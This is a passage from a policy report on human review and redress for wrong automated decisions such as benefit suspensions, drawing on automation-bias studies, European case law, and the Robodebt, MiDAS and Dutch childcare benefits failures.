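In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose between equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, they picked white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI system favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. The participants were members of the public recruited online, but professionals may do no better. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and reported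 in 2025 that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a course on AI, six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

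Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no automation bias in three Dutch experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants had to decide which teacher's contract not to renew. They saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence and were told it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more often than the expert. This does not rule out overreliance on the algorithm, since participants could have trusted both sources too much.

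Evidence from real work is also more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help them decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

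The call workers had the caller's account and the family's records, which could contradict the score. The people in the Washington experiment had no such evidence, because the candidates were equally good on paper. Perhaps reviewers catch errors mainly when they have evidence that the system did not use. The tasks are too different to prove this. If so, complaint reviewers would have an advantage, because the claimant gives them a payslip and a reason to doubt the file. But nearly all of these experiments tested people making a first decision, so there is little direct evidence on how well complaint reviewers perform.

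### Ten thousand suspensions

Suppose the welfare office suspends 10,000 benefits a year and 8% of the suspensions, or 800, are wrong. If reviewers look at every case and catch 30% of the errors, they correct 240. If they catch 80%, they correct 640.

The lower figure is plausible. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists got about 20% of the readings right, and the most experienced got about 46% right.

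The time spent on each review also matters. A glance at the score and a summary might take three minutes, opening the employer records and comparing the entries might take 20, and a review after a complaint, with a payslip and a phone call, might take an hour. Suppose also that 40% of the wrongly suspended people complain, along with 5% of the rest, for a total of 780 complaints. All of these numbers are assumptions, and nobody has measured how the catch rate in a benefit office changes with the time spent on each case.

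| Who reviews what | Staff hours | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case in advance, 3 minutes, 30% caught | 500 | 240 | 560 |
| Every case in advance, 20 minutes, 80% caught | 3,333 | 640 | 160 |
| Complaints only, 60 minutes, 30% caught | 780 | 96 | 704 |
| Complaints only, 60 minutes, 80% caught | 780 | 256 | 544 |
| Quick check in advance, then good review of complaints | 1,184 | 419 | 381 |

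Measured by the total number of errors prevented or corrected, a good complaints procedure does hardly better than a three-minute check of every file. But someone whose payments were wrongly suspended and who complains has an 80% chance of getting them back from good reviewers, and only a 30% chance from poor ones. The right to a remedy belongs to that person, so an office can't defend a poor complaints procedure by pointing to the errors it prevented for others.

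The 20-minute check corrects 400 more errors than the three-minute one and takes 2,833 more hours, or about seven hours for each additional person helped. That seems a reasonable use of time when the alternative is a month without income. The estimate in the last row is probably too optimistic, since errors that survive a first check are likely to be harder.

The catch rate can also mislead if nobody checks how many correct suspensions were lifted. A reviewer who lifted 30% of all suspensions at random would also catch 30% of the errors, but would restart payments in 2,760 cases where the office had been right to suspend them.

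Judging reviewers by how often they agree with the software is just as hard. A perfect reviewer of all 10,000 cases would confirm 92% of them. A reviewer who never overturned a correct result would confirm 93.6% if they caught 80% of the errors, and 97.6% if they caught 30%. After *SCHUFA*, a high confirmation rate is a warning sign, but it can't show on its own that reviewers are rubber-stamping.

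### Designing the review

The Dutch data protection authority has written the most practical guidance on this, although it mainly covers human intervention before a decision is made. The authority consulted on a draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and published the final version that July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention in automated* (2025). The design below combines the guidance with the legal tests and the experiments, but neither the guidance nor any court prescribes it.

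#### Evidence before the score

People tend to stick with their first impression. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a label such as "potential fraudster", or a score displayed in red, can lead reviewers to a conclusion before they have looked at the file. A score can also change people's priorities. In a 2021 experiment by Green and Chen with 2,140 participants, seeing a risk prediction made people more cautious about granting government home loans, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%.

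The reviewer's first screen could therefore show the declared income, both employer entries with their sources and the payslip, and ask for the reviewer's own figure for March. After typing €900, the reviewer would see that the system used €1,800 and would have to explain the difference. The score has to appear eventually, because the complaint may be about the score. All of these features are routine to build. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs of this type on 199 people and found that participants relied less on wrong advice, though they liked the most effective designs least.

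#### Independence from the first decision

A caseworker who confirmed the suspension in May has a reason to confirm it again in June. The case system can easily block the assignment of a complaint to anyone named in the decision record. It is harder to keep the reviewer outside the fraud team's chain of command. The head of benefits set the threshold at 0.65, so a reviewer who reports to that person is badly placed to decide whether it is lawful. A small office may have to share reviewers with neighbouring offices, which costs money.

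#### Power to override

Reviewers may have formal authority to change a decision but not know how to use it, or be afraid to. In an example from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, a manager sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never learned how to change it in the system. In Poland, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into categories of support. The staff handbook said the system recorded every change, and staff rarely corrected a profile because they feared punishment for mistakes.

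Extra work also discourages people from rejecting wrong suggestions. Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 participants check AI suggestions in a data-entry task. Those who had to supply a correction for each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. If confirming a suspension takes one click and lifting it takes a form and a supervisor's signature, the office should expect reviewers to confirm too many. The two choices should take the same effort. Lifting the suspension should also restart the payments without a second request to the fraud team.

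#### Recorded reasons

The reviewer should give reasons for either result, such as "one employer entered twice, payslip shows €900, suspension lifted", that anyone with the file can check. Reasons also protect the organisation by helping it prove that the review was meaningful. *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), says that the tax authority (Belastingdienst) may select cases automatically if meaningful human intervention follows. In its reply, the Belastingdienst listed among the regulator's concerns that the human intervention was not always meaningful, or that the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to prove that it was.

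#### Planted test cases

An office can estimate how often its reviewers catch errors by slipping in cases with known errors, which Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens compares to mystery shopping. The cases should be fictitious, so that no real person waits for money because of the test. Fifty are enough for a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 15 of them, the true rate is probably between 19% and 44%, and if they catch 40, it is probably between 67% and 89%. The office should also include some correct suspensions to see how often reviewers wrongly lift them.

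The office should use the results to improve screens and allow more time per case before it disciplines anyone. Otherwise it would recreate the fear that kept the Polish staff from correcting profiles.

### Whether the reviewer could be an AI system

Cost alone makes an AI reviewer attractive. At $4 per million tokens, a language model could read 10,000 files of 40,000 tokens each for $1,600, while thorough human checks would take 3,333 hours. The model doesn't get tired, and it could compare both employer entries in every file, including those of people who never complain.

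Where it applies, Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires human intervention. French rules on administrative appeals and EU rules on platforms' content decisions also prohibit a purely automated answer. The right to a tribunal, under Article 6 of the Convention or Article 47 of the EU Charter, presupposes judges.

Article 13 of the Convention is more open, since no judgment requires a person to review each complaint. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. If human reviewers catch 30% of errors and the AI system catches 80%, it is hard to tell a claimant without income that human review is the more effective remedy.

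However, an AI reviewer can fail in the same way as the system it reviews. If it receives only the total of €1,800, it will confirm the suspension as confidently as the fraud model did. If both systems come from one provider, or the fraud team writes the reviewer's instructions, the reviewer is not independent in the sense of *Khan*. It also can't phone the employer unless somebody has given it that power, and a claimant whose problem fits none of the expected categories may need it to make that call.

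The safest way to use an AI reviewer is to let it restore payments on its own when it finds a mistake, but have it pass every other complaint to a person, who reviews it without first seeing a recommendation from the AI. The claimant then still gets a human review if the AI misses a mistake. If it wrongly restores a payment, the office loses some money that it may be able to recover. The claimant should also be able to skip the AI stage, because even a short delay can matter when the rent is due.

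## Correcting the decision and repairing the harm

A reviewer who accepts the payslip can restart the claimant's payments the same day, but redress has to address more than the stopped payments. By then the claimant may be behind with the rent, another agency may hold the false income figure, and the next import from the employer database may create the duplicate again.

### Five forms of reparation

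The UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2006), adopted in December 2005, list five forms of reparation. The Principles create no new legal obligations. They concern gross violations of human rights, which a wrongly suspended benefit will almost never be. But the UN Human Rights Committee mentions much the same forms in its general comment on ordinary violations of the Covenant, so the list is a reasonable guide to what full redress includes. The last two columns of the table apply the list by inference.

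| Form | Meaning in the UN principles | What the office and its system need | In the suspended-benefit case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Restoring the person's original situation where possible | A link from the decision to each of its consequences | Payments restart, the office pays the arrears and deletes the fraud flag |
| Compensation | Payment for damage that can be assessed in money, including lost opportunities and moral damage | Dates and effects of the decision, as evidence of what it caused | Late-rent charges, bank fees and distress |
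| Rehabilitation | Medical, psychological, legal and social help | A way to identify who needs help | Debt advice, or help finding a flat after an eviction |
| Satisfaction | Ending the violation, establishing the facts, apologising | An accurate account of what happened | A letter stating that the office counted the wages twice |
| Guarantees of non-repetition | Reforming the laws and practices that led to the violation | A changed rule and a test that it works | The import program checks for duplicates |

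Restitution and the duplicate check are routine to build. Rehabilitation depends almost entirely on people and money. Satisfaction costs little, but an office may avoid it for fear of lawsuits. A person accused of fraud may still want the letter as much as the arrears.

Compensation is often hard to get because the person has to prove the harm. In *Iovchev v. Bulgaria* (2006), a case about detention conditions, the European Court of Human Rights criticised courts for refusing compensation only because the applicant had not sufficiently proved non-material damage. It held that there is a strong presumption that such conditions cause distress. By analogy, an office that stopped someone's only income for months should not demand a medical certificate before accepting that this caused distress. The analogy is imperfect, since inhuman detention is a more serious wrong.

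### When a challenge must suspend the decision

A remedy has suspensive effect if the authority may not carry out its decision while the challenge is pending. The leading judgment is *De Souza Ribeiro v. France* (2012, reproduced on lagen.nu). French police arrested a man in French Guiana in January 2007 and ordered his removal. He applied to the administrative court at 3.11 p.m. the next day, and the authorities had deported him to Brazil by 4 p.m. The court later declared the removal order illegal, and he eventually received a residence permit.

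A remedy must automatically suspend removal where the person risks death or torture, and in cases of collective expulsion. This rule does not cover complaints that concern only private and family life, as this one did. Even for those complaints, an independent authority must have a real chance to examine the case before removal, and 49 minutes was too short for that. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 13 and awarded €3,000 for distress. It rejected a claim of €32,000 for financial losses because it saw no causal link between the losses and the violation.

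Outside expulsion cases, a power to suspend the decision may be enough. In *Özgür Radyo* (2006), about a broadcasting ban in Turkey, the Court accepted a remedy that allowed judges to suspend the ban, even though they had refused to do so. Later compensation is not enough where the delay itself decides the matter. In *Kuppinger v. Germany* (2015), a father needed a way to speed up proceedings about contact with his young child, and compensation could not replace it.

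#### Stopped benefits

None of these judgments requires a benefit to continue during an appeal. Lost money can usually be repaid, which favours giving relief after the appeal. The argument for suspending the decision during the appeal is strongest where the benefit is the person's only income and they could lose their home because of a delay.

American constitutional law makes almost the same distinction. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state ended welfare payments, because an eligible person could be left with nothing to live on while waiting. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it did not require a hearing before disability benefits ended, since those benefits do not depend on financial need.

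In the earlier example, an office suspends payments 10,000 times a year, and 320 of the 780 people who complain are right. If a complaint takes two months and the benefit is €600 a month, restarting payments to all complainants while their complaints are pending would provide €384,000 to people entitled to it. The office would also pay €552,000 to people who were not entitled to it, and would have to recover that money. It would probably receive more weak complaints as well.

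This still seems justified for a subsistence benefit, since the office can recover money in instalments more easily than a claimant can get back a lost flat. A cheaper option is to pay enough for rent and food immediately, and the full amount if the office misses its deadline. The office must warn claimants that they may have to repay the money if they lose. The payment software needs only a "contested" status that restarts payments without erasing the original decision.

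#### Blocked accounts

Automatic suspension works less well for a blocked bank account. If the bank is right about the fraud, somebody else's money could be gone within minutes of unblocking the account. The bank could instead allow limited withdrawals for living costs and have a person review the block within a day or two.

When a platform locks out a driver, the reason for the block affects whether the driver should be allowed to work during the review. A driver blocked for low ratings could probably keep working, but one accused of assaulting a passenger should not. If the accusation proves false, the platform can pay the driver's lost earnings. This is inference, and no court has set these rules for automated blocks.

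### Following an error through the system

To correct more than one file, the office needs data lineage, a record of where each piece of data came from, what programs did to it and where the result went. Suppose the welfare office also sent a fraud flag to the city's housing office. The lineage would then be:

employer file of 16 April → duplicate entry → recorded income of €1,800 → score of 0.71 → suspension → flag at the housing office

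Staff can trace this chain backwards from the suspension to find the cause, or forwards from the employer file to find everything the error affected.

#### The source record

Deleting the duplicate from the fraud team's copy helps only until the next import. The office has to correct the source database or change the import program. Article 16 of the GDPR gives the claimant a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay.

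If another agency holds the source data, the correction has to reach that agency too. The CJEU's *Proximus* (2022) supports this by analogy. A subscriber had withdrawn consent to appear in telephone directories, and the Court held that a regulator could require the directory publisher to inform the phone company that had supplied the data and the other publishers that had received them.

#### The decision and its recipients

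Reversing the suspension means restarting the payments, paying the arrears and cancelling any penalty that followed. The false income figure may also have reduced a housing supplement or triggered a demand for repayment. Without lineage records showing which decisions used that figure, the claimant would have to discover and contest each one separately.

Article 19 of the GDPR requires the office to tell every recipient of the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The office must also name the recipients if the person asks. To do either, the office must have logged what data it sent to whom.

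It is less certain whether the duty covers the score, because the model calculated 0.71 correctly from a false figure. The better view is that a score based on someone else's income, or on income counted twice, is also inaccurate. Article 19 also does not require recipients to confirm they have acted. If the housing office has already rejected the claimant's application, deleting the flag will not reopen it. A well-designed system would ask each recipient whether it had used the data in a decision.

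#### Other people affected by the same error

The 16 April import created duplicates for 212 people. Suppose 90 of them lost their payments, and a rerun with the duplicates removed brings 61 below the threshold. The other 29 would have been suspended anyway. If 40% of wrongly suspended people complain, as assumed earlier, about 24 of the 61 would do so. The office should restore payments to all 61 without waiting for the other 37 to complain.

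#### The model or rule

The simplest fix is to have the import program stop when two entries share an employer, a month and an amount. A person can have two contracts with one employer, so staff should ask about a match before deleting an entry. The office can also keep the claimant's case as a test that every new version of the software must pass.

A new rule may harm people the old one did not. Before adopting it, the office could run both versions on last year's cases and have staff check those where the outcome changes.

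### Removing a person from a trained model

If the office used the claimant's case, labelled "confirmed fraud", to train a new fraud model, correcting the decision does not remove the false example from the model. Removal is easy for simple statistics. If 1,000 recorded incomes average €1,200, removing one of €1,800 changes the average to (1,000 × 1,200 − 1,800) ÷ 999, or €1,199.40.

A neural network learns through a long series of small adjustments:

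*wₜ₊₁* = *wₜ* − *η* ∇*ℓ*(*wₜ*, *xₜ*)

Here *wₜ* stands for the model's weights at step *t*, *xₜ* for the record it learns from, and *η* for the size of the step. ∇*ℓ* gives the direction in which the model's error on that record rises fastest, so each step moves the weights the opposite way. Each step starts from weights shaped by all earlier records. If the claimant's record came at step 5, every later step would have been slightly different without it, and subtracting the fifth adjustment doesn't undo those differences.

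The reliable way to remove a record's influence from a model is to retrain the model without it. That may take minutes for a small fraud model but can cost millions for a large language model. In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. With 20 equal parts, removing one record means retraining on about 5% of the data, though the combined model may be less accurate.

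Other methods adjust the weights of a trained model, but it is hard to check that they worked. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models treated this way retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after a common form of compression.

The claimant rarely needs the model to be retrained. One false training example among a million barely changes anyone's score, and an office can correct the claimant's decision without touching the model. Retraining matters when one error has mislabelled many people, because the model may learn to score similar people as suspicious. The lineage should therefore record which data each model version was trained on.

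### Three failures on a large scale

The best-known failures of automated benefits decisions involved technology very different from today's AI. Robodebt applied a fixed formula, and Michigan's MiDAS mostly followed programmed rules. The Dutch tax authority did use a learning model, but only to choose which applications to check, and officials caused most of the harm by applying a harsh interpretation of the law.

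#### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority reclaimed a whole year's childcare allowance from parents who had made small mistakes, such as leaving out a signature or underpaying their own share of the costs. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The authority's risk model, in use from 2013, treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor.

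About 69,500 parents applied for redress by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report published on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications site. The government told the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament, that it had paid over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. Recognised parents received about €40,400 on average, which implies roughly 42,000 recipients. About 60% received the minimum of €30,000.

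In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, yet the first assessment of nearly all applications took until the end of 2025. Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses. The government wants to make all of them an offer by the end of 2027, but one of the bodies handling the claims completes about 300 a month and needs to reach 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026) reports that two district courts have continued to impose penalty payments on the benefits agency.

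A flat payment is quick and spares people from proving each loss. The case law of the European Court of Human Rights can permit this. In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the Court accepted that mudslide victims who had received housing and an allowance under a general scheme could not claim the rest of their property losses. But a flat payment depends on knowing who the victims are. Sources close to the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If so, at least €600 million went to the wrong people, and real victims waited longer. The ministry is not reclaiming the money.

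The harm also extended to the parents' children. In an interim judgment in November 2026, the Hague District Court held that the state had acted unlawfully towards the children of one affected mother, because it could have foreseen that years of debt collection would harm them (summarised in Van Arendonk, *Rechter oordeelt*, 2026). *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (EenVandaag, 2026) reports that a promised review of the files of children whom the authorities had removed from their families is not going ahead for now.

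A record of each family's exact mistake, and of how much of the allowance it affected, would have revealed the disproportion early and made the victims easier to identify later. Regular counts, by nationality, of the people the model selected could have exposed the discrimination.

#### Robodebt

Robodebt took a person's annual income from Australian tax records, divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months without a job. The formula would assign them A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing, and produce a debt they did not owe.

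The robodebt scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). A payout of more than A$1.8 billion followed in 2020 (SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*), and a first class action added about A$112 million in 2022. SBS notes that the 2022 settlement did not account for information a Royal Commission later uncovered, so the lawyers appealed.

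The Federal Court approved a new settlement of A$475 million on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says people who choose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, about thirteen years after the scheme began. The Federal Court of Australia's notice (2025) proposed reserving A$403.55 million for the claims, or about A$3,200 for each of the roughly 125,000 people who registered.

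Compensation can itself cause an automated error if another system treats it as income. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* explains that the government is therefore exempting the payments from income tests, tax and recovery rules.

The simplest control would have been to block any debt that rested only on an average, with no payslip for that fortnight. Requiring a recorded legal basis for each debt would also have helped, because internal lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. From 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, set aside several of these debts as unlawful. The agency neither appealed those decisions nor changed the formula, so people who did not appeal kept receiving the same demands. An agency could prevent this by searching for similar cases after every successful appeal.

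#### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Until August 2015, the system could determine automatically that a claimant had committed fraud. Much like Robodebt, it spread employer-reported income across weeks in which the person may not have worked. It then sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer opened, and treated failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect it.

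The agency used MiDAS to accuse about 40,000 people of fraud. It later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings and reversed 93% of them. The state refunded about $21 million and agreed in 2022 to pay a further $20 million. A judge approved that settlement in January 2024, more than ten years after the system started.

Two inexpensive controls could have stopped this within weeks. A log of unopened messages would have shown that a failure to reply proved nothing. A review of 20 randomly chosen findings would have found about 19 wrong ones, given the 93% error rate.

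#### What carries over to AI

An AI system can repeat an error just as quickly, send the same unhelpful letters and leave the same people to prove it wrong, but finding everyone affected may be harder. Australia could identify the debts that relied on averaging because the faulty formula was known. A learned model may be wrong about people who have no obvious feature in common, and a language model may treat two identical files differently. The office would then need old versions of the system, stored inputs and random checks to find the people it had wronged.

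### Harms too small for one person to sue over

Suppose a pricing model overcharges 200,000 insurance customers by €15 a year because of a faulty address database. The insurer gains €3 million a year, but each customer has little reason to go to court over €15. The UN principles say states should try to develop procedures for groups to claim reparation together, and EU law partly provides for such claims.

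Since 2023, the Representative Actions Directive has let approved organisations sue businesses on behalf of consumers, to stop an infringement and to obtain compensation. It covers infringements of the GDPR and the AI Act, so a consumer association could sue the insurer. It does not help people claiming welfare benefits, because a welfare office is not a trader. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a non-profit body act for people who authorise it. Countries may also let such a body act without authorisation, but not to claim compensation.

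In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU made small claims easier by holding that compensation for non-material damage under the GDPR does not require a minimum level of seriousness. But each person must still prove some damage, which is difficult in a claim on behalf of 200,000 people.

Choosing the right procedure is another obstacle. De Gregorio and Demková (2024), in *The Constitutional Right to an Effective Remedy in the Digital Age*, argue that the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act have added remedies but also fragmented them, so protection depends on how well the authorities cooperate. One faulty system could lead to complaints to both a data protection authority and a market surveillance authority, with neither able to order everything the group needs.

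#### Equality bodies and Article 77

Equality bodies can look for patterns that no individual can see. Two EU directives from 2024, which member states had to implement by June 2026, require these bodies to be independent, adequately funded and able to investigate. Each country must also give them a role in court but can choose what it is, such as suing on behalf of victims or in their own name.

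Article 77 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is meant to give such bodies evidence. It lets national authorities that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, obtain any documentation that the Act requires for a high-risk system listed in Annex III, if they need it for their work. If the documents do not show whether someone's rights were violated, the authority can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the system. In the hiring example, an equality body could request tests of whether the screening tool marks down applicants over 50, without waiting for a rejected applicant to find proof.

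The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have routed requests for documents through the market surveillance authority, which could slow them down. More importantly, most of the documentation does not have to exist until the duties for Annex III systems begin in December 2027. Article 77 also gives access to evidence but no power to award compensation or reverse a decision, so the equality body would still have to take its findings to a court or an authority that can.
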